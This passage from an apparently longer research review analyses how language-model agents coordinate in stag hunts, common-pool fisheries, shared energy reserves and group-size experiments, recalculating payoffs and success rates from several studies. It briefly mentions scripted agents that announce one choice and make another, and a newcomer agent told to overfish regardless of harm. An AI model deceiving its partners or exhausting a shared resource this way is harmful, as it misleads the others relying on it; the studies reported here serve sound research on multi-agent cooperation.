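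The ten-player game requires much more trust than the four-player game. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all nine others join is above 60%, compared with 30% for the three others in the four-player game. If agents choose independently, each of the others must be about 94.5% likely to hunt stag in the ten-player game, but only 67% in the four-player game. The table of required probabilities shows that both the payoffs and the group size contribute to this difference.

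| Payoffs | Four players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|
| Stag 10, hare 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Stag 20, hare 12 | 0.84 | 0.945 |

Only the top-left and bottom-right combinations have been played. Comparing them cannot isolate the effect of group size, because the payoffs, models, number of rounds and prompts also differed. The ten copies hunted stag far more successfully than the four different models did without messages, even though the ten copies played a more demanding game.

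Ilami and Heydari measured each group's total earnings, giving slightly less weight to each later round. Groups with no links averaged 2,082 points and fully linked groups averaged 2,408. With the same weighting, a group would earn about 2,566 if everyone always hunted stag and 1,540 if everyone always hunted hare. A successful round earns the group 200 points, while a failed one earns between 12 and 120, depending on how many agents hunted hare. The stag hunt must therefore have succeeded in between 53% and 80% of rounds in groups with no links, and between 85% and 93% in fully linked groups, with rounds weighted the same way.

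Groups without links earned only about half of the possible gain over hunting hare, although Ilami and Heydari describe their play as near-optimal. Average earnings suggest that seeing others' choices helped, but the researchers found no significant trend as the number of links rose. When they compared individual groups, a fully linked group was slightly more likely to earn less than an unlinked one, even though fully linked groups earned more on average. A few unlinked groups that did very badly would explain this. With only 12 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Changing the arrangement of 40 links had no significant effect either.

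The researchers made this hunt difficult by requiring all ten agents to take part, because in pilot runs the model coordinated easily when fewer were needed. But the prompt also encouraged stag. It described the payoff from coordinating as "far more" than the payoff from hare, and it required "at least 10 agents" without giving the size of the group. The agents therefore had no information at the start that a single hare hunter would spoil the hunt. As in the four-player game that omitted the number of players, they may have been less uncertain than the payoffs warranted.

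### When the program changes an agent's choice

In the main experiments of *Be Careful Who You Trust*, agents in groups of two, three or five chose in turn, for up to four rounds. Each gave a public choice, a level of confidence and a one-sentence reason. A program then switched some agents' choices from stag to hare or from hare to stag, and the model wrote a new reason to fit the switched choice. The other agents didn't know that this could happen. Each group consisted of copies of the same model, and the payoffs were those given earlier for pairs.

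The researchers focused on groups of five in which the hunt succeeded if at least three agents chose stag. This rule is forgiving because hunting stag is worthwhile for an agent who believes each of the others is about 39% likely to do so, compared with 84% if all five had to join. The table compares how often the hunt succeeded with how often it would have succeeded under the agents' original choices.

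| Agents whose choices the program reversed | Success by original choices | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 97% | 97% |
| Four of five | 78% | 12% |

The reversals themselves caused most of the collapse. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses three of those choices, only two stag hunters remain and the hunt fails. The agents' own choices changed much less. The 78% figure still doesn't show what would have happened without reversals, because agents later in the order had already seen reversed choices. The experiment also had no groups of five without reversals for comparison.

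Agents that had seen only stag choices were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than agents that had seen only hare choices. For six of the seven models, the chance of choosing stag generally rose as the public record made success look more likely. The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, responded only weakly. The study did not vary the record independently of other factors, so some of this association may have other causes.

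These altered reports differ from the lies in the four-player game because the program changed both the report and the choice that counted toward the hunt. An agent that saw "hare" therefore had correct information about what would affect its payoff and was right to trust it. In the four-player game, a scripted agent that announced "stag" and hunted hare gave the others wrong information about what would count. The researchers acknowledge that testing the effect of misleading communication alone would require changing the report but not the real choice.

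They also replaced some agents' choices with random ones instead of always reversing them. In the first round, the hunt then succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 61% under consistent reversal. A higher rate would be expected, since a random replacement matches the original choice about half the time. By the third round, both rates were 71%. In a small comparison, the researchers found no significant difference between groups that mixed different models and groups of copies of the same model.

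## Language-model agents sharing a common pool

In a stag hunt, an agent that expects the others to cooperate does best by cooperating too. In a common-pool game, this depends on the payoffs. In the simplest design, an agent never gains by holding back. When the stock regrows from month to month, agents can benefit from holding back if they care enough about the future and expect the others to hold back too.

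### A pool that starts afresh each round

In the common-pool game of Kumar and colleagues, ten players share 100 tokens, and whatever they leave is tripled and split equally among them. The game is a dilemma because a player who takes one more token gains 1 and loses only 0.3 of the split, ending up 0.7 ahead. The other nine players also lose 0.3 each, so the group loses 2.

In the 0.5% of results that came near the best outcome, players took at most 2 tokens on average. The small models that did well in the minimum-effort game took almost the maximum of 10, while the larger models that did less well there took between 4.1 and 5.3. Average earnings in this game equal 30 minus twice the average amount taken, so the larger models earned 19 to 22 tokens per agent and the small ones 10 to 11.

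Groups of larger models therefore did better because agents left tokens that each could have gained by taking. Taking about half is neither an equilibrium nor the best outcome for the group. It may reflect a compromise between the two, or just a preference for the middle of the scale. Kumar and colleagues mention that people extract 40–60% of the socially optimal level in such games, but that figure can't serve as a comparison because the optimum here is to take nothing.

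### How the incentive changes with group size

With *N* players, a player who takes a token loses 3/*N*. The table shows this loss for different numbers of players. Kumar and colleagues tested the last four sizes in the table, using two teams of 3, 5, 8 or 10 players each.

| Players | Cost to the taker of taking one token | Net gain to the taker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
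| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Two players would have no dilemma, because each would do best by leaving every token in the pool. With four or more, a player always gains by taking tokens, and gains more as the group grows. Whatever the group's size, the players never have two good ways of matching one another, as they would in a coordination game.

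Adding players to a common-pool game can strengthen the incentive to take more. Agents that take more in a larger group might therefore just be responding to that incentive, even if they expect the same of one another as before. In a minimum-effort game, adding players makes high effort riskier but doesn't change the reward for matching the others.

### Adding sanctions

Kumar and colleagues also ran a version in which agents saw what each teammate had taken and could then punish teammates, but not members of the other team. Each sanction token reduced the sender's payoff by 1 and the target's by 2. An agent gained 7 by taking ten tokens instead of none, so four teammates who each spent one sanction token would reduce its payoff by 8 and make the excess unprofitable. But each of the four would lose 1 that round, and would benefit only if the target took less later.

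The option to punish did not help. After allowing for model and group size, play was 0.048 further from the best outcome with sanctions than without them, equivalent to taking about half a token more. According to Kumar and colleagues, similar sanctions reduce extraction by 30–60% in human experiments. It is unclear from this result whether agents rarely punished one another or punishment failed to change their behavior. The prompt for this version also stated that eight players would split the pool, although ten were playing. That mistake should have made restraint slightly more attractive, so it does not explain why agents took more.

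*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites evidence from a public goods game that reasoning models avoid paying to punish others and contribute less themselves. Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference between the "thinking" and ordinary versions of their models, so the pattern may not hold across games.

### A lake that regrows

Much of the later work on agents and common pools builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a model act as fishermen on a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then learn what each has caught and discuss it in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. A full run lasts twelve months, but the prompt doesn't include a final month. Each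 agent's stated goal is to maximize its long-run income.

A full lake can sustain a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. Suppose an agent can either take 10 tons every month or request the whole lake in the first month. When requests exceed the stock, the program gives out the fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents whose requests are not yet filled. The table shows one agent's approximate catch over twelve months.

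| | The other four take 10 a month | The other four ask for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **You take 10 a month** | 120 | 10 |
| **You ask for everything** | 60 | 20 |

These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, because the best reply is to do what the others do, whether they show restraint or grab. Boczoń and colleagues' repeated dilemmas had the same structure when players chose between plans for the whole game.

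The comparison depends on the agents not knowing when the game will end. In a known final month, no agent would have a reason to leave any fish. A ton left in the lake the month before would double to two, but if all five agents then took as much as they could, the agent that left it could expect only 0.4 tons back and would do better to take the ton immediately. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so a known ending would turn the game back into a dilemma.

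### One month of overfishing

The table of plans leaves out smaller excesses, which are more tempting. For example, one agent might take 20 tons from a full lake while the other four take 10 tons each.

| | Fish at start | Total catch | Fish left | Fish next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1: one takes 20, four take 10 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Month 2: everyone takes 10 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
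| Month 3: everyone takes 10 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

In the fourth month, the agents want 50 tons but only 20 remain. A catch of 10 tons each was sustainable when the lake was full, but once the agents have overfished a single time, the same catch empties it. In a minimum-effort game, one low choice can ruin a round, but the next round offers the same payoffs, so past rounds matter only through what players expect of one another. In GovSim, past overfishing also reduces what the agents can safely take.

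The agents can repair the damage if they act in time. If all five take 6 tons in the second month, 50 remain and the lake is full again in the third. Over the two months, the agent that overfished catches 26 tons and the others catch 16 each, whereas each would have caught 20 if nobody had overfished. The overfisher comes out ahead even after helping with the repair, so slight overfishing creates a dilemma unless the others penalize it. GovSim therefore contains both kinds of problem, because the agents share an interest in preserving the fish stock but each also has an interest in taking somewhat more than its share.

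### How long the fish lasted

Piatti and colleagues also used the same arithmetic in two other settings, a pasture where sheep graze and a river that factories pollute. Each model played five runs in each setting. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all twelve months, for models with at least one such run.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53 |
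| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

These rates are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the other models emptied the pool in the first month, before they could talk. GPT-4o's agents kept the fish alive every time but caught an average of only 71 tons each out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109.

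Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery game with three runs per model in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again lasted twelve months, and the older small models again failed within two. Among the models new to the game, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months and caught 119 tons per agent, almost the maximum. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, emptied the lake in the first month.

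Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the agents' inability to foresee the long-term effects of greedy choices. To test this, they added a hint to the agents' memory giving the most that every agent could catch without shrinking the stock. The hint lengthened survival by four months on average. In the reproduction, it increased GPT-4o-mini's survival from one month to twelve, and the agents took the maximum catch.

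Llama-3-70B's results complicate this explanation. When asked for the largest equal catch that would maintain the fish population, the model answered correctly every time. When asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time, and its agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run. With the hint, every run lasted twelve months. The model could do the arithmetic but did not use it unprompted. Another possibility is that it predicted that the others would overfish. The hint gives every agent the same number, so it may have helped them coordinate as well as plan.

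*Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the hint out of its version of GovSim because the hint would supply the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a learning program that has the same idea built in without words. It learns a single action for all five agents, and each agent catches 120 tons in twelve months. This result confirms that the best outcome is achievable, but the program doesn't have to predict what other agents will do, because it chooses for all of them.

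### When others make up for an excess

Discussion helped agents keep their catches within a sustainable share. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for four of the better models, overfishing rose by 22%. Survival also fell by about a month on average, though that drop could have been chance. In the fishery, GPT-4o's share of excessive catches rose from under 1% to 32% without discussion, yet the fish stock still lasted twelve months in every run. Smaller catches by other agents, or in later months, must have made up for the excess.

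In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into sustainable habits before a greedy newcomer joined. The newcomer was instructed to make money and not to care whether the fish disappeared. The fishery survived in all five runs, but the shared resource did not survive in any of the pasture or pollution runs. In one fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then reduced it after discussion with the others.

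Curvo and colleagues varied the number of agents that overfished by mixing GPT-4o-mini with models that could sustain the lake on their own.

| Group | Average months survived | Runs that lasted twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | All |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | One in three |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | None |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | None |
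| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | None |

A single GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. The DeepSeek-V3 agents also took less than their usual share when the fish stock needed to recover. When more agents overfished, fewer fish remained to rebuild the stock, and the first month's catch often decided the outcome before the agents could talk.

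The four GPT-4-turbo agents failed with only one such partner, even though that partner also reduced its catch after discussion. Their average of 3.7 months is close to the result in the worked example, where everyone returns to 10 tons too soon. In these runs, 69% of catches exceeded an equal sustainable share, which is consistent with the agents also returning too soon but doesn't prove it. A group can persuade an agent to stop overfishing and still fail if it then goes back to a limit that suited a full lake.

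Rules can help a group survive while the stock is large enough to support every member. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five GovSim agents wrote and enforced their own rules, which could penalize large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. When fish were abundant, this raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the harvest could no longer support all five. At that point, however well the agents coordinate, they cannot all survive unless they have saved enough beforehand.

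### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under milder scarcity in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each managed an electricity user with its own generation and battery. Each user had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus energy every day and needed 10 kWh every night. The agents could cover the 2.75 kWh shortfall from a shared reserve, reduce their demand by up to 3 kWh, or let the utility supply the shortfall at a high price. They could also contribute energy to the reserve.

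The reserve started half full, at 30 kWh, the level at which it regrew fastest. An empty reserve did not regrow at all, and heavy use reduced its capacity. The agents could not exchange messages or see one another's past requests. Each agent's goal was to maintain its own service for the whole run. The run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know its length. The prompt included a warning that heavy use would lower future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve.

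Together, the four users needed 11 kWh a night beyond their own supply. The researchers kept this constant and changed how fast the reserve refilled. In the harshest condition of the main comparison, it could replace at most 9.17 kWh a night, which left a shortage of 1.83 kWh. Each agent could have covered its share of the shortage by cutting demand by about 0.46 kWh, well within the 3 kWh available. If the reserve ran out, each would be short by 2.75 kWh every night.

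To judge whether depletion was avoidable, the researchers calculated two benchmarks. In the first, a "social planner" chooses one policy to maximize service for all four users. In the second, "open access", each user maximizes its own service given what the others do. Both depend on the weight given to future rounds. With a weight of 0.95, each round counts 95% as much as the one before, so a round ten steps ahead counts about 60% as much as the present one. With a weight of 0.90, it counts about 35%.

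The table shows the reserve gap, which is the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it regrows fastest, as a share of that level. A gap of zero means the reserve never ended a round below that level. Each figure for a model comes from ten runs.

| | Demand 20% below peak regrowth | Demand equal to it | Demand 10% above it | Demand 20% above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
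| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Social planner, either weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, weight 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open access, weight 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could meet demand and ran it down when regrowth fell slightly short. In the harshest condition in the table, 29 of 30 runs ended with the reserve empty or nearly empty. Because of their earlier draws, the agents had to buy power from the utility, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

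### Whether this was a coordination failure

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion a coordination failure, meaning that independent choices produced an avoidable harmful outcome. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil used the term more narrowly, for cases where there are two stable outcomes and the group settles on the one that is worse for everyone. Whether the depletion fits that narrower definition depends on how much weight the agents gave the future.

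In the open-access calculation, a roughly stable pattern of self-interested play preserves the reserve at a weight of 0.95. Draining the reserve might also be stable, since an agent that held back while the other three drew heavily would mostly be saving power for them. If so, the label fits, but the calculation did not establish that draining is stable. At 0.90, self-interested play drains the reserve under scarcity, although a planner would still preserve it. Agents with this weight face a dilemma that confidence in one another would not be enough to resolve.

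The results resemble the more impatient benchmark, most closely for Grok. But they differ from it in another test, where demand and regrowth were both higher and demand was still 20% above peak regrowth. The agents' reserve gaps in that test were between 0.63 and 0.72, compared with 0.19 for open access at a weight of 0.90. One fixed degree of impatience therefore does not explain all the results. The benchmarks also assume that play continues forever and that each user follows a constant policy, while the agents played for 24 rounds and could change their choices.

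More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 in the harshest condition of the main comparison but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok. Since the incentives had not changed, Gemini's improvement suggests that poor planning caused at least part of its failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve regrows and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. Putting one agent in charge of all four users would help separate these explanations. If that agent also drained the reserve, the problem could not be what the agents expected of one another.

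## What happens as groups of agents grow

People in minimum-effort games coordinate well in pairs but fail in large groups. The results described so far can't show whether agents do the same, because most come from groups of a single size. Several other studies have varied the number of agents, from two to thousands. But few of these used a game with a safe choice that leaves everyone worse off, as the lowest effort does in a minimum-effort game, and without such a choice a group can't fail in the same way.

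### What grows in a larger group

Adding agents can change four things at once. Each agent's payoff may depend on more players' choices, as it did in the large human groups. The prompt may state a larger number of players. Each agent may have more messages or past choices to read. Each agent may also get back less of what it contributes.

The number of agents stated in the prompt may affect coordination by itself. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, four agents coordinated better when the prompt omitted this number. The stated and actual numbers can also differ by accident. In one version of the minimum-effort prompt that Kumar and colleagues print, each agent reads that it is playing with seven others, organized into two groups of five, which would make ten players rather than eight.

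How much agents see of each other's choices can also change how a group plays. Ilami and Heydari ran six games, including the stag hunt described earlier, with groups of ten agents and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. In three games, copying the others generally suits the group, and earnings rose or stayed the same as agents saw more. In the other three, agents could gain by free-riding or did badly by crowding into the same option, and earnings tended to fall. Groups in the public goods game did best when agents saw none of each other's individual choices. A larger group could therefore do worse just because its members have more behavior to imitate.

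The incentive to cooperate weakens as groups grow in some games but not in others. In the common-pool game of Kumar and colleagues, an agent gives up more by showing restraint when the group is larger, while the reward for matching the others in a minimum-effort game stays the same.

### Minimum-effort games with 6 to 20 agents

Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing the human result. They ran their minimum-effort game with two teams of 3, 5, 8 or 10 agents each. The lowest effort across both teams set everyone's reward, so the groups had 6, 10, 16 or 20 players. The game has a safe but worse equilibrium at effort 0, and the large student groups fall within this range of sizes.

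They found no clear effect of group size in their regression. The estimate was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.000, on a scale where 0 is the best outcome and 1 is the equilibrium they use for comparison. If the estimate is per added agent, increasing a team from three agents to ten would bring play 0.007 closer to the best outcome, which is less than a tenth of a unit of effort in the minimum-effort game.

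But this estimate combines all six of their games, and adding players affects each one differently. In the public goods game, a token given to the team's pool returns 0.67 to the giver in a team of three and 0.20 in a team of ten, so agents in larger teams have more reason to keep their tokens. In the collective-risk game, players must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. If the target stayed at 100 tokens over ten rounds, each player's fair share would fall from 1.67 tokens a round with six players to 0.5 with twenty. Falling effort in one game could therefore cancel out improvement in another. The regression lets average scores differ between games, but not the effect of group size. The appendices list the group sizes used in each game but don't give minimum-effort results by size.

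Average effort can also be a poor guide to earnings when groups differ in size. Suppose each agent independently chooses effort 10 95% of the time and effort 0 otherwise. Average effort is then the same at every group size, but larger groups earn much less.

| Players | Average effort | Chance that someone chooses 0 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.5 | 26% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 40% | 2.5 |
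| 16 | 9.5 | 56% | −0.7 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 64% | −2.3 |

Average effort could therefore stay flat even when the failure that the game is meant to detect occurs. Kumar and colleagues have released their data, so it may be possible to calculate each group's minimum and compare group sizes for this game alone. They caution that they tested a relatively narrow range of sizes. That matters less for the comparison with students than it would for a claim about hundreds of agents, but the smallest group still had six players. In the human results that Weber collected, most of the decline had already happened at that size, so even a perfect analysis of these games could miss the difference between a pair and a group of three.

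### Stag hunts and team games

*Be Careful Who You Trust* includes stag hunts with two, three and five agents, some of which required every agent to join. The payoffs stayed the same at each size, the prompt stated the number of players, and hare was a safe but worse choice. However, the program that reversed agents' choices interfered with every group of three or five in the main experiments, so the effect of group size is hard to isolate. A single reversal changes a third of the choices in a three-player group and a fifth in a five-player group, so a difference between them could come from the share of reversed choices rather than group size.

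A comparison of pairs with teams also changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of group size. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play a single round without messages, after telling them that the other players ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy. In the two-player games, most models scored above 0 on average, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 0.77 and 1.00 whatever the number of options.

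Results were much weaker when four to six agents played in two teams. One team game rewarded both teams when similar shares of their members chose each option. With two options, the best models scored only 0.13, and eight of the eleven scored below 0. With three options, one of the best models, Gemma 4 e4B, fell from 0.13 to −0.12. The models did better in a game that rewarded both teams only if each had enough members choosing the right option. All eleven scored above 0 with two options, although most of that advantage disappeared with three.

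Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that agents in teams struggle because they have to predict how their teammates will split between the options, while an agent in a pair has to predict only one partner. This is plausible, but the team games had different rules from the two-player games. The researchers also left their two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so the team averages come from smaller models. The stag hunt, which has a safe but worse equilibrium, appeared only in the two-player set.

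### Reaching a total together

Larger groups can also fail when nobody has a reason to play safe. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared people and agents in a game where each player submits a number and the group tries to make the total match a hidden target. Players can't talk or see one another's numbers. After each round, they learn either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. A game ends when the group hits the target or after 15 rounds.

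The human data came from an earlier experiment with 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. Maini and colleagues used agent groups of the same sizes and gave them the same targets. The table shows the average number of rounds needed, with unsolved games counted as 15. The models in the table were prompted to reason step by step.

| | Too high or too low: 2–3 players | Too high or too low: 10–17 players | Exact error: 2–3 players | Exact error: 10–17 players |
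|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.29 | 12.85 | 4.34 | 11.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.72 | 13.65 | 5.37 | 12.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.65 | 12.60 | 5.02 | 12.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.09 | 14.60 | 8.98 | 15.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.21 | 14.10 | 10.34 | 14.75 |

When the feedback gave only a direction, all four models beat people in small groups, but three did worse than people in large ones. Large human groups needed 3.6 more rounds than small ones, while large agent groups needed 6.0 to 6.9 more than small ones. With exact feedback, people did better at both sizes, but the comparison is less clear because Gemini's large groups never hit the target within the 15-round limit, so how much worse they would have done is unknown. Only four sessions used groups of ten or more, so the figures for large groups are uncertain.

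The hard part of this game is dividing a correction among the players. If ten players are 30 short, they need to add 3 each on average. If each adds the full 30, the group overshoots by 270. Agents tended to overreact. For every 10 units of error, agent groups changed their total by about 14 on average, while human groups changed theirs by about 8.

Some people also simplified the task by keeping the same number for the whole game, which left fewer players to make adjustments. In games with exact feedback, 4% of people did this in small groups and 19% in large groups. No agents did this, whichever model they used. Human groups also improved from one game to the next, while most agent groups did not.

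*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect in a guessing task with groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents. Each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, if a group of three succeeded 80% of the time, a group of fifteen would succeed about 60% of the time. The study describes the effect as consistent with results from human groups.

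These tasks show that agents can have more trouble coordinating in large groups, and in one case more trouble than people have. They don't test the minimum-effort finding, because every player wants the same total and no choice guarantees a payoff if the group misses that total. The agents fail because they can't work out who should adjust. Players in a minimum-effort game all know which effort would be best, but they may still be afraid to choose it.

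### Following a majority

Agents may also have trouble settling on one of two equally good options. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent one of two opinions at random. At each step, a randomly chosen agent read a list of everyone else's opinions and chose its own again, until each agent had updated about ten times. The agents earned nothing for agreeing.

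For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing opinion A followed the formula

chance of A = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β* × *m*)]

Here *m* is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force because it measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group holds A, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 1, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the majority. If *β* is 2, it chooses A 69% of the time and the majority tends to grow.

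Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force in a larger group. De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold at about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. At the threshold, an agent in a group of *N* that already agrees still has about a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of choosing the other opinion, so about one agent strays each time the whole group updates. Occasional slips cause the same problem in a minimum-effort game.

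For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. Together, these effects produced a critical size beyond which complete agreement became very slow to reach. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well short of its critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest number tested. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and more capable models generally had larger critical sizes, so these limits are probably out of date.

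In this experiment, agents in larger groups also had longer lists of opinions to read. The models handled simple counting tasks about equally well at every list length, so miscounting is unlikely to explain the weaker majority force. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a long list from that of knowing that many agents are involved. It also had no payoffs and no better opinion to agree on, so a divided group had failed to agree but had not fallen back on a safe, inferior outcome.

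### Larger populations with the same prompt

Keeping the prompt the same at every group size gives a cleaner test of how size affects a population. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that meet in random pairs and each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt describes at most its last five encounters and doesn't mention the population. The incentives, the stated number of players and the amount to read therefore stay the same as the population grows.

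The researchers reached such large numbers by first measuring the probability that a model would choose each word, given each possible memory of up to five encounters. They then used these probabilities to simulate the agents, instead of querying the model for every choice. The simulations closely matched smaller experiments in which the models were queried directly.

As populations grew, they became more predictable. For any given model and pair of words, large populations that reached agreement always ended on the same word. In one example, GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White":

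| Population | Chance of ending on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early matches on one word can decide the outcome in a small population, but they have less influence in a large one, where the model's usual way of responding to past encounters decides it. The population may not settle on the word that agents chose at the start. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

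These results don't necessarily conflict with those of De Marzo and colleagues, whose large groups stopped agreeing, because the two studies used different standards of agreement. De Marzo and colleagues required every agent to hold the same opinion. Flint and colleagues counted a population as agreed if 98% of recent encounters were matches, and let simulations run for up to 1,000 rounds. Their agents also responded to a few recent partners instead of a list that grew with the population. Even so, large Llama populations failed to settle on one word for two of the eleven word pairs.

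Flint and colleagues' groups always had two players under the definition of group size used here, because only one partner's choice affects an agent's payoff. Their game is therefore closer to the random pairs in the 1990 experiment than to its large groups. Both words also earn the same points, so a population can't settle on one that scores worse. But if the same process operated in a stag hunt, large populations would reliably reach one outcome while small ones varied, as groups of people did in the riskier bank-run experiments.

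### Hundreds of agents and the spread of successful strategies

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied large groups by asking models for complete strategies instead of individual choices. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words and then turned them into programs. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy, using that word or a synonym, and others asked for one that served the group. The programs played 20-round games in which each received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

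The researchers then simulated 512 users, each starting with one of the models and either a selfish or a collective instruction. After several games, a user compared earnings with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other user had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 repetitions. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

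| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The larger groups did far worse in every game, but in two of the games, size also made cooperation less rewarding for the individual. A player in the public goods game who gives up one unit gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, a player who takes double the sustainable amount from a full stock gains the same at either size, but reduces the next round's stock by 16% in a group of 4 and by only 0.8% in a group of 64. Agents in the larger group therefore lose less by overusing the pool, even if they are certain everyone else will show restraint.

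Neither the public goods game nor the common-pool game tests the minimum-effort finding. The public goods game has no better equilibrium for players to reach. The common-pool game is also a dilemma when players know it lasts 20 rounds, for the same reason that a fishery with a known final month is.

The collective-risk game comes closer. A player who contributes gives up 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. If nobody contributes, each player earns 1, and no one can do better by contributing alone. If exactly half contribute, the contributors earn 2 and the others earn 3, and no one gains by switching. Contributing nothing is therefore the safe equilibrium, but everyone earns less than when half contribute. With 64 players, welfare would be 24% if nobody contributed, almost the same as the 23% that Willis and colleagues found in their large groups.

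Groups reach that outcome differently than in a minimum-effort game. If everyone else contributes, a player earns 3 by holding out and 2 by contributing, so the game fails the usual test for a coordination game. Contributing raises a player's payoff only when it brings the group exactly to its target. The chance of this must be above 50% for contributing to be worthwhile in a single round. When the other players choose independently, the chance is never above 44% in a group of 4, and is at most about 10% in a typical even split among 64. Imitation can then spread free-riding because free riders in a successful group earn more than its contributors. In a minimum-effort game, by contrast, a player who chooses less than the others lowers their own payoff too.

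Imitation can also favor free riders in smaller groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a six-player collective-risk game and found that, in simulated evolution, players who always gave their fair share lost out to those who gave less.

Some larger groups did well when users did not change strategies. Willis and colleagues tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs from a single model. In the common-pool game, Claude and GPT groups given only collective instructions achieved high welfare at every size. Gemini groups given the same instructions did well with 4 members but reached only 50% welfare with 64. The effect of size therefore depended on the model and on what its users asked for, even though growth weakens the incentive to cooperate in this game.

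### A direct test

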